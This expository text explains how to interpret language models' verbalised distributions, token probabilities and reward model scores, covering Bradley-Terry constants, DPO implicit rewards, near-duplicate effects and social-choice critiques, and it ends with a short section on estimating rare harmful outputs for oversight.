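Researchers who use models to simulate surveys can also ask a model to write out the whole distribution, for example what percentage of Democrats would choose each option. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared these verbalised distributions with the probabilities of the option letters. It measured the spread of each distribution by normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equal. The table below gives averages over six models and three sets of survey questions. The last column shows the share the top option would have on a four-option question if the other three split the rest equally.

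| Distribution | Normalised entropy | Share of the top option |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.32 | About 90% |
| People's answers | 0.75 | About 65% |
| Verbalised percentages | 0.85 | About 55% |

The letter probabilities are much sharper than human opinion, and the written percentages are slightly too flat. In a separate test on the World Values Survey, the two methods gave different top answers on 37% of questions, averaged over three models. The written percentages matched the distribution of people's answers more closely overall, but their top answers were no more accurate.

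A flat distribution can also match people's opinions by coincidence. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia had the second-closest match between its people's opinions and the percentages from OLMo-3.1-32B, although the model had seen hardly any Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is spread almost evenly over the options, so nearly any flat distribution would fit.

Liu and colleagues call the letter probabilities the model's behaviour and the percentages its knowledge. "Behaviour" is accurate for their prompt, which demands a single character, under greedy decoding. They did not test free text, where the mismatches that Wang and colleagues found could reappear. The sharpness of the letter probabilities also depends partly on the temperature.

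Repeated sampling can produce an equally narrow range of answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to name one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. It named Chicago O'Hare every time at temperature 0.2 and 97% of the time at temperature 1. When they asked for a distribution instead, a single answer covered about 35 airports. The two results are consistent, because the best guess about one traveller can stay the same even if travellers vary. A model can describe a population but fail to imitate it, a difference that *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the "knowledge-to-simulation gap".

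*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that the distributions models stated were usually closer to people's than those obtained by repeated sampling, but that models trained on human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked to state a distribution.

Stated numbers are a poorer guide to a model's own certainty. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the confidence models express in words is less reliable than their token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5, and that the figures for rival answers often add up to more than 100%. Models write percentages as text, so a model can learn plausible figures for a group of voters from its training data, but it may have no comparable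 source for its own chance of being right.

### When the readings disagree

Each method answers a different question about the same model.

| What the researcher records | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Letter probabilities, rescaled | Which letter the model favours if the next token has to be one |
| Many complete answers, sorted by meaning | How often the model reaches each answer with the chosen settings |
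| Summed log-probability | How likely one exact wording is |
| Per-token log-probability | How predictable that wording is, token by token |
| Expected rating | The average of the ratings the model might give |
| Verbalised percentages | What the model writes when asked to describe a group or its confidence |

Complete answers are the standard for judging what users will see. If the probabilities of the answer letters give a different result, the letter measurement is usually faulty. In that case, reading the letter probabilities at a later position or pooling more wordings should make the two results agree. On the science questions, for example, the disagreement mostly disappeared once the model had written its reasoning.

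A disagreement that survives such checks can reveal something the written answer doesn't show. In *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), Fan, Fu and colleagues gave 16 models that accept pictures a problem together with the models' own earlier reasoning about a different picture, which had led to a different answer. Some models wrote the right answer for the new picture, but their per-token log-probabilities were still shifted towards the old answer. When the researchers deleted the evidence from the models' new reasoning and let them continue, the models gave the old answer in 69% of cases, compared with 7% when they had never seen the old reasoning. With the evidence left in place, the figures were 10% and 1%. The correct answers therefore depended on evidence that only just outweighed the old reasoning.

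## What does a reward model's score mean?

Developers often train language models to write responses that score well with a reward model. The scores usually come from choices between pairs of responses, so they have the same limits as utilities inferred from choices.

### From comparisons to a loss

To train a reward model, developers show people (or another AI model) two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, as Lambert sets it out, gives each response a positive strength p and assumes that

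P(i beats j) = p_i ÷ (p_i + p_j).

Developers set p to e^r, where r is the reward model's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r_i then gives

P(i beats j) = e^r_i ÷ (e^r_i + e^r_j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As in training a language model, the loss is minus a log-probability, here that of the recorded choice:

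loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected) = ln(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)).

If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.313.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) interprets the Bradley-Terry model as a random utility model in which the Gumbel noise is the personal bias of a random annotator. Under that assumption, a score difference of 1 means that 73% of annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response. It doesn't show how much better they would find it. A small improvement that everyone notices, like the extra dollar in Debreu's example, can produce a larger score difference than a big improvement that divides opinion.

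### A separate constant for every prompt

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and add a number C(x) that depends only on the prompt. The difference between two responses to that prompt is

[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt changes neither the loss nor the ranking of the responses. This is shift invariance again, but the constant can differ between prompts because training never compares responses to different prompts.

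| Response | Original score | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|
| Tax question, chosen | 3 | −1 |
| Tax question, rejected | 2 | −2 |
| Request for a poem, chosen | 1 | 3 |
| Request for a poem, rejected | −1 | 1 |

The loss is the same in both columns, 0.313 for the tax question and 0.127 for the poem. But the better tax answer scores 2 points more than the better poem in one column and 4 points less in the other. We therefore can't compare a score of 3 on one prompt with a score of 1 on another without a further assumption about what fixes the constants.

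The constants can even affect a choice between two responses to one prompt if a developer combines several reward models. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 2 and 0, another scores them at 0 and 1, and a cautious developer takes the lower score for each response. A and B tie at 0. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores would make A win by 2 to 0, and subtracting 5 would make B win by −4 to −5. The second model scores B 1 point higher than A in all three cases. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) calls the minimum and the median of several reward models meaningless for this reason. Averaging avoids the problem, because the average favours A by 0.5 whatever the constants are.

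### What the constant does to the trained model

When developers train a language model on the scores, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with, called the reference model. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence from the reference model,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding C(x) to the scores raises the average by C(x) whatever the language model does, because its probabilities add up to 1. The penalty doesn't change, so the same model is still the best one. The solution shows the same thing:

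π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x).

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities the trained and reference models give to the response, and Z(x) is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Adding the constant to the scores multiplies both the top of the fraction and Z(x) by e^(C(x) ÷ β), so it cancels. In theory, a developer who uses the scores only for this kind of training can ignore the constant. Some developers still shift the scores to average zero, which makes training less noisy.

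Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula around to express the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry probability. Developers can therefore use the log-probability ratios directly in the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The log-probability ratio multiplied by β is the model's implicit reward. The example below has three possible responses and a β of 1.

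| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Trained probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2 | 0.343 | 1.23 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.379 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.278 | −0.77 |

Each implicit reward is lower than the original by ln Z(x), which is 0.77, so the differences between responses are still 1. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every set of Bradley-Terry rewards has an equivalent in this form. Using this form is a convention, like subtracting the normalising term from logits to get log-probabilities.

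C's implicit reward is negative because training made C less likely. This doesn't mean that people disliked C. If all three original rewards were 100 points higher, C's implicit reward would still be −0.77. The trained model's log-probabilities are also a poor guide to the reward. A has a higher reward than B, but B is the most likely response after training because A was so unlikely before training.

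### Selecting responses across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by pooling responses to many prompts and keeping the highest-scoring 30%. Changing the prompt constants can completely change which responses pass this filter. It doesn't affect pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, which is the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that the model ranks as people did.

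*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the quality of filtered responses directly. Its main test used HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each scored the same 1,512 responses, four to each of 378 prompts. The 454 responses that each model scored highest had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model. Random selection would have given 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings themselves would have given 3.73.

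Most of the shortfall from 3.73 came from taking too many responses from some prompts and too few from others. Changing only how many responses each prompt contributed could have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order of responses within prompts, which is all that pairwise accuracy measures, would then have added at most 0.06.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then changed only the constants. They subtracted from each score the reward model's average score for 12 other responses that two language models had written to the same prompt. The rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, depending on the reward model. In the worst case, half of the selected responses changed, and the new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced.

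The original constants must therefore have contained useful information, even in the three models trained only on pairwise choices. Those models lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, while the three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. This is probably because a single network scores the responses to every prompt. If it learns to score responses with factual errors lower, all four responses to a prompt will score low when they all contain errors. The Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee this, however.

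The constants can also mislead. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, people's average ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Part of that increase may reflect a real difference in quality, because the responses in the two datasets come from different sources.

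### Why ratings fix a level

Some developers train a reward model to predict ratings, using the squared difference between the score r and the rating h as the loss. For several responses to one prompt, the average loss splits into two parts:

average of (r − h)² = variance of (r − h) + (average r − average h)².

Adding a constant to every score leaves the variance unchanged but changes the average score, so the loss penalises it. Suppose two responses have ratings of 3 and 1. Scores of 3 and 1 give a loss of 0, while scores of 8 and 6 give a loss of 25. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.127 for both pairs of scores.

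To test whether this matters, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models in three ways. The first version used the correct average rating for each prompt, the second used averages shuffled between prompts, and the third left out the part of the loss that contains the averages. They tested all three on 1,123 new prompts.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
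| Pairwise accuracy with correct averages | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Pairwise accuracy without averages | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Gain in selected rating over no averages | 0.095 | 0.118 |
| Gain in selected rating over shuffled averages | 0.122 | 0.111 |

Leaving out the averages gave higher pairwise accuracy but worse selections. Using the correct averages improved the selections by only about a tenth of a point on the 0 to 4 scale, but the gain appeared in every repetition of the training. In a separate experiment with response pairs from HelpSteer2, the larger model trained with correct averages selected responses rated 0.180 points higher than those selected by a Bradley-Terry model.

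It is unclear how much improving the selection helps in practice. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned language models on data filtered with either the original or the centred scores, and found no difference in the results. The level of a score is also only as meaningful as the ratings used to train the reward model. If people rate answers to hard questions more generously, the reward model will learn to give those answers higher scores too.

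### Explaining one score or a difference

In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the prompt constant C(x) depends only on the prompt, so its gradient with respect to the words of the response is zero. It therefore doesn't affect an attribution that divides credit among those words with the prompt held fixed. An attribution to the words of the prompt, however, includes the gradient of C(x), which the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain.

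Suppose the word "urgent" in a prompt raises a reward model's score for a long response by 3 and its score for a short one by 3.5. An explanation of the short response's score credits the word with 3.5. Another reward model could subtract 3 from every score whenever the prompt contains "urgent" and still make the same predictions about people's choices, but the word's credit would fall to 0.5. An explanation of the difference between the short and long responses' scores credits the word with 0.5 in both models, and this is the part of the word's effect that influences which response ranks higher.

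The same applies to parts of the network that raise the scores of all responses to a prompt equally. The choice of foil still matters, as it does for language models. If a response is short and polite, comparing it with a long one may draw attention to its length, and comparing it with a rude one to its tone.

Explaining a single score makes more sense if the reward model learned from ratings. The word "urgent" might then receive credit because people gave higher ratings to answers to urgent questions.

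### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3.

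Two reward models from the same developer scored tokens quite differently. The Gemma-based one gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based one ranked "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, which the researchers suspect is a side effect of training on examples of harmful text.

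The constant doesn't affect most of these results because, with only one prompt, it adds the same amount to every token's score. That can't change the order of the tokens or the shape of the distribution. The average score ranged from −30.4 in one reward model to 16.6 in another, but this doesn't show that the first model rated the answers as worse. The researchers compared models by rank correlation, which ignores both the level and the scale of the scores.

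They also used prompts about the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. Ranking tokens by the sum or difference of their scores on two prompts is safe, because the constants again add the same amount for every token. It is not safe to compare score levels between prompts. In a search for short strings of tokens with extreme scores, the highest score found was 9.4 for the "greatest" prompt and 4.6 for the "worst" prompt, and a difference between the prompt constants could explain that gap. The scores also spanned 22.0 points for the "greatest" prompt and 17.1 for the "worst" prompt, which different constants could not explain.

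The design is also weak because it scores isolated tokens, while developers mostly train reward models on full responses. The results may therefore be poor evidence of how the models score ordinary answers.

Christian and colleagues found that language models' log-probabilities gave "messier" rankings, with tokens such as "The" and "A" high on many lists, probably because they can begin so many answers. Subtracting each token's log-probability after the "worst" prompt from its log-probability after the "best" prompt removed much of this effect. In newer and larger models, the result began to resemble the scale from "Love" to "Despair" that the researchers saw in the reward models. For the "best" prompt, all ten reward models also tended to give higher scores to more common words, although only two still did so clearly after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were.

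A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), compared the ranks of words within each of 54 prompts, so it could combine the prompts without comparing score levels. On positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The language models they were built from differed in the same way in their log-probabilities.

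The follow-up also treated the log-probability ratio between two language models as an implicit reward, as in direct preference optimisation. The raw ratio gave extreme scores to tokens that neither model would write. For example, if a token's probability is one in a trillion in one model and one in a billion in the other, the log ratio is 6.9. The researchers therefore multiplied each ratio by the token's average probability in the two models. When they scored the change from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model this way, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. The weighting makes it easier to find differences that users would notice, but the weighted score is no longer a Bradley-Terry reward, because the difference between two tokens' scores isn't a log-odds.

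### Ways to make scores comparable

Centring removes a prompt's constant by subtracting the average score for that prompt. *Helping or Herding?* builds a version of this into training, with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This helps when combining reward models, because it gives them all roughly the same zero for a given prompt. It works poorly for comparisons across prompts, because if all the responses to one prompt are excellent and all those to another are wrong, both sets still average near zero. The losses on HelpSteer show how much useful information centring can remove.

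Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead measure each score from that of a reference response to the same prompt. They train the language model on

u = ln σ(r − r_reference),

where σ is the sigmoid. Under the Bradley-Terry model, u is the log-probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. Without the reference, the sigmoid would make the result depend on the arbitrary constant. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become −0.13 and −0.69, which are 0.57 apart. Subtracting 5 from both scores first would put the results 1.96 apart.

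The sigmoid also changes how much an improvement counts. If one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, then with a β of 1, training on the raw scores raises the odds of the better response over the other tenfold, while training on the transformed scores raises them by only 1%. Wang and colleagues found that the transformation improved models trained to be both helpful and harmless. Subtracting the reference score alone would not have changed the ideal trained model, so the benefit presumably comes from the sigmoid.

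A score measured relative to a reference is clear for one prompt, but scores for different prompts are comparable only if their references are equally good. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that", which are about equally harmless after any prompt. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of scores for the model's own sampled responses. A response with that score might be excellent if the question is easy but wrong if it is hard.

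Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. If people compare a tax answer with a poem, the result links the two scales, and enough such comparisons leave only one undetermined constant for the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues argue that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that people label pairs from different prompts more accurately on average, because the responses tend to differ more in quality. In one of their examples, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varied as much between prompts as the quality of responses does within them, the same formula would give 72.5% for pairs from different prompts.

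The proof assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the size of the quality gap. That seems doubtful when comparing a tax answer with a poem, because they share few qualities to judge them by. The annotators would also need to know whether to choose the more valuable response or the one that does its own task better, and the scores would mean something different in each case.

Another approach replaces the single score with a probability for each point on a rating scale. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the probability that people prefer one response is the probability that a rating drawn for it is higher than a rating drawn for the other. A wide spread of ratings can mean that the reward model is unsure or that people disagree. But a fixed scale doesn't by itself determine how high the ratings should be. If the model is certain that two responses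 rate 3 and 2, raising both ratings by 4 points leaves the predicted preference unchanged.

The method therefore also uses labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad, and trains the model to put its ratings in the matching part of the scale. For the version with 32 billion parameters, this barely changed the average result on four benchmarks, from 74.2 to 73.9. Tests of how well a model ranks responses to the same prompt would show little benefit even if the labels had made the model's scores much easier to compare across prompts.

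Developers can also convert a reward model's scores without changing the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends this calibration step when a system needs a probability that a response is acceptable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted several conversions on half of the HelpSteer prompts, using people's ratings and the scores of the reference responses. On the other half, no conversion clearly improved the selection of responses over the original scores.

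## What goes wrong when reward training ignores similar options?

The Bradley-Terry loss compares two responses at a time. Some developers instead show people a longer list, ask for the best response and train the reward model with a softmax over the whole list. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) derives such training methods for a single best choice and for a ranked top few. A softmax with one fixed score per response assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so it has the red bus and blue bus problem. Near-duplicates are common in lists of a language model's responses because the model can phrase one answer in many ways.

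### Two copies of the popular answer

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, showed that near-duplicates can make a reward model favour the kind of response that fewer people like. Suppose 60% of judges like one kind of response and 40% like another, and no judge cares which response of their favourite kind they get. A list contains two responses of the popular kind and one of the other. The 60% split evenly between the first two, so the three responses are chosen with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A softmax reproduces these figures if the less popular response scores higher than each of the others by

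ln(0.4 ÷ 0.3) = ln(4/3) = 0.29.

With one response of each kind, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the popular response correctly scores 0.41 higher. The judges' tastes are the same in both cases.

If all three responses had the same score, a softmax would predict that the popular kind wins two thirds of the time, because it makes up two thirds of the list. It wins only 60% of the time, so training lowers its score. When a language model writes the lists, the result depends on the popular kind's average share of the lists that contain both kinds. If the model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, this share is 50% in lists of two, 60% in lists of three and 66% in lists of four, so the popular kind scores higher than the other kind with two responses, ties with three and scores lower with four. In lists of three or four, the popular kind's score falls further as the model writes it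 more often.

Training a language model on the scores can magnify a small gap. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, a gap of 0.29 in the wrong direction multiplies the odds of the popular kind by (3/4)¹⁰, or 0.056. A model that wrote the popular kind two thirds of the time before training would write it 10% of the time afterwards.

### An experiment with four responses

Xu and colleagues also tested the problem on real text. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. They then used GPT-4 to simulate the judges, prompting it to choose the best informative answer 70% of the time and the best concise answer 30% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, regardless of how many GPT-4 responses were in the list.

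The researchers then trained reward models built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, with 800 queries in each training set. They tested the models on 1,000 new pairs of responses, each with one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4.

| Responses in each training query | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 | About 70% |
| One from GPT-3.5, three from GPT-4 | Below 50% |

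Always favouring GPT-4 would give an accuracy of about 70%, so the first reward model did about as well as it could. The second tended to favour GPT-3.5. In its training lists, 75% of the responses came from GPT-4, but a GPT-4 response was chosen only 70% of the time, so a softmax fits best when the GPT-3.5 response scores about 0.25 higher.

The paper's explanation of this result contains an arithmetic error. It imagines a judge who picks a concise response over an informative one with probability 2/5. Xu and colleagues write that, under IIA, adding two more informative responses would raise this probability to 2/3. But IIA keeps the odds against each informative response at 2 to 3, so the probability would fall to

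2 ÷ (2 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 2/11, or 18%.

A judge who sees the informative responses as interchangeable would pick the concise one 40% of the time. A softmax fitted to that 40% must score the concise response 0.69 higher than each informative one, even though the judge usually prefers informative answers.

The experiment used one question and simulated judges, though Xu and colleagues report similar results with other prompts. The reversal also required a high proportion of similar responses. If GPT-4 had written two of the three responses in a list, its share of the list would have been 67%, less than the 70% of choices it received, and the same arithmetic predicts a correct ranking.

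### Log-probability as the reward

Some methods reward a response using the language model's log-probability for that response. One of them, inclusive learning, is meant to produce each kind of response as often as people prefer it. Xu and colleagues showed that inclusive learning can fail even when every query contains only two responses.

Suppose the popular kind has 10 equally likely wordings and the other kind has n. People choose the popular kind in 60% of pairs, so training makes each popular wording 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other kind. The total probabilities of the two kinds are then in the ratio 10 × 1.5 to n, and the popular kind's share is

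15 ÷ (15 + n).

With n = 10, the share is 60%, as intended. With n = 100 it is about 13%, and with n = 1,000 it is 1.5%. Training fixes the relative probability of each wording, so an answer's total probability grows with the number of ways to phrase it, whereas in surface form competition that total is fixed.

Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long responses, since an idea that takes a thousand words can be phrased in far more ways than one that takes ten. They proved that a related method, sequence likelihood calibration, has the same flaw, but their experiment with real text did not test either method.

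Direct preference optimisation avoids the problem because its implicit reward is relative to the reference model. If the reference model writes each kind half the time, each of the 100 less popular wordings starts out a tenth as likely as a popular one. With a β of 1, training on the same choices multiplies the odds of the popular kind by 1.5, so the trained model writes that kind 60% of the time, whatever n is.

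### Splitting lists into pairs

Ordinary pairwise training of a reward model avoids the first failure. When people compare one response of each kind, they choose the popular one 60% of the time, however many similar responses appear elsewhere in the data. Xu and colleagues suggest developers could convert choices from longer lists into pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws.

Whether the conversion works depends on what the judges reported. Suppose they picked only the best of three responses, and the developer records that the chosen response beat each of the others. The less popular response beats a given popular one in 40% of lists and loses to it in 30%. In the remaining 30%, the judge chose the other popular response, so there is no comparison between these two. The odds are still 4 to 3, so the Bradley-Terry loss produces the same wrong gap of 0.29.

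If the judges rank the whole list, each popular response beats the less popular one in 60% of the rankings, and the reward model ranks the responses correctly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that developers often convert rankings into pairs. Counting the two popular responses as one option would also work, but the developer would have to recognise that they are equivalent.

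### Duplicates in pairwise data

With more than two kinds of response, duplicates can distort pairwise training too. Suppose the data are unlimited and every response can have any score. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when, for each response y,

average of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))) = average of P(y beats z),

where both averages are over the responses z that y might face in the data. The left side rises with y's score, so responses with a higher average win rate get higher scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that this ranking is the same as the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century.

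A response's average win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose response A beats each of responses B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. A response counts as winning half the time against itself or a copy.

| Response | Average win rate with one C | Average win rate with two copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.567 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.550 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.383 | 0.413 |

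Adding a copy of C moves B into first place because B does especially well against C, even though people still prefer A to B 60% of the time.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding a near-duplicate can substantially change the rewards from standard pairwise training, however similar the two responses are. They proposed weighting each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data, and proved that this makes training robust to near-duplicates if people's rewards change smoothly between similar responses. Near-duplicates then split the weight that one response would have had. In the example above, giving each copy of C half of C's original weight restores A to first place.

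To illustrate the problem, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of judge, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Standard training gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, art came first. Adding the near-duplicates hardly changed the rewards from the weighted version.

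The test shows that duplicates can change the top answer, but not how often this happens in practice. Procaccia and colleagues doubt that ordinary answers to this prompt would divide so neatly into topics. The weights also depend on how the developer measures the distance between responses. If the measure treats two different claims as near-duplicates because they share most of their words, the method will give each too little weight.

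### When everyone agrees and the model does not

If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response has a higher average win rate, so a reward model that can set each response's score independently ranks the two correctly. Real reward models compute all their scores with the same parameters and can get even a unanimous preference wrong. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows this for linear reward models, which score a response by adding up its weighted features.

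*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simple example of how this happens. In a version with numbers, a judge values one unit of the first feature at 0.5 and one unit of the second at 1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Judge's value | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | About 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
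| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | About −0.01 |

The squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. Training puts almost all the weight on the first feature because that best separates A from B and C. This reverses the order of B and C, but they are so similar that the mistake barely affects the loss. With several judges, disagreement can have the same effect as an explicit limit on the weights, because a large score gap produces a high loss whenever a judge prefers the lower-scored response.

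More flexible reward models don't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that it persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for a class of small neural networks. In their polynomial proof, the judges agree only about two near-duplicates. A polynomial of high enough degree could fit any one such example, but polynomials of any fixed degree fail on some other example.

They also proved that linear reward models respect unanimity under certain conditions, including that the differences between compared options are equal in size and spread evenly across all directions in the feature space. Real data won't meet these conditions exactly, but the result suggests that choosing which pairs people compare could help. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the training algorithm and reports fewer violations of unanimity and majority preferences.

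### One score for people who disagree

Even without duplicates, one set of scores can misrepresent a divided population. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider three equally large groups whose choices between summaries follow the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
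| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they beat each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so pairwise training ranks them first. Shirali and colleagues think this promotes mediocrity. However, the first group's gap of 4 reflects how consistently its members choose, and they don't necessarily care more than the third group does. Without a way to compare strength of preference between people, ranking by average reward isn't clearly better than choosing the compromise.

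Anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward. Suppose three quarters of people favour A over B by 1 nat and the rest favour B by 4. A wins 55% of comparisons, although B's average reward is 0.25 higher. A would also win 55% if everyone favoured it by 0.21 nats, but then A would have the higher average. Procaccia and colleagues proved that no training method can recover the average for every population, even with unlimited data and only two types of people. More information about each person can help. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction that needs two comparisons from the same person, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long people take to choose.

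In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with scores equal to s times the utilities. A larger s means more consistent choices. If each person makes one comparison, then for any method, the best achievable average utility can be about s/2 times what that method achieves. For standard reward training, this ratio is at least about s in the worst case when s is large. If the trained model must also stay close to its reference model, the ratio can grow exponentially with s.

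A method called Nash learning matches the s/2 limit in both settings. It uses no scores and looks for a model whose responses people prefer to any rival model's at least half the time. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), standard training chose the majority's favourite of two options but switched almost entirely to the other one when a third was added. A method based on the same idea as Nash learning kept the majority's favourite. Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates don't affect this kind of method, but near-duplicates can, however close they are.

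Another approach keeps the utilities but drops the assumption of independent noise. *MixDPO* (2026) applies the mixed logit, in which utilities vary between people, to preference optimisation. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studied a model with correlated normal noise and proved that pairwise choices cannot determine the correlations. For example, if all the options have the same average utility, every pair splits evenly, regardless of which options are similar. Choices of the best of three do determine the correlations, although a softmax mispredicts choices from such lists when some options are similar. If people choose "dog" half the time and "cat" and "feline" a quarter of the time each, the split shows that the last two are similar.

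On real data, this information improved predictions only slightly. In a dataset where everyone ranked the same kinds of sushi, the correlated model predicted 68% of choices and the ordinary softmax model 66%. On ratings of jokes and films, the two models were within a percentage point of each other. The correlations mattered more for choosing a set of options. For the best menu of two, the softmax model selected two kinds of tuna, while the correlated model selected tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to different people than tuna does. More people found their favourite sushi on the second menu.

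## Which quantity should an oversight tool report?

The right quantity depends on the overseer's task. Estimating how many harmful responses a model will produce requires a probability, but an overseer looking for traces of hidden training may learn more from the logits of tokens the model almost never writes.

### How often will it happen?

To predict how often a model will do something, an overseer needs the total probability of all responses that count as doing it, under the temperature and sampling rules that users will get. The probability of a first token is often a poor substitute, because the full response can differ from what that token suggests.

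Suppose an update raises the probability of a dangerous response from one in a million to one in a thousand. On a probability chart that runs from 0 to 1, the line rises by only 0.001. But the expected number of dangerous responses per million queries rises from 1 to 1,000. The log-probability rises from −13.8 to −6.9, which is easy to see on a chart.

A log scale is good for displaying rare risks, but averaging them on that scale can be misleading. Suppose half of all queries have a failure probability of one in 100 and the other half one in 100 million. The average log-probability corresponds to a probability of one in 100,000, or 10 failures per million queries, but the average probability is about 0.005, so the expected number is about 5,000 per million.

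In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They compared one greedy response per request with 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1.

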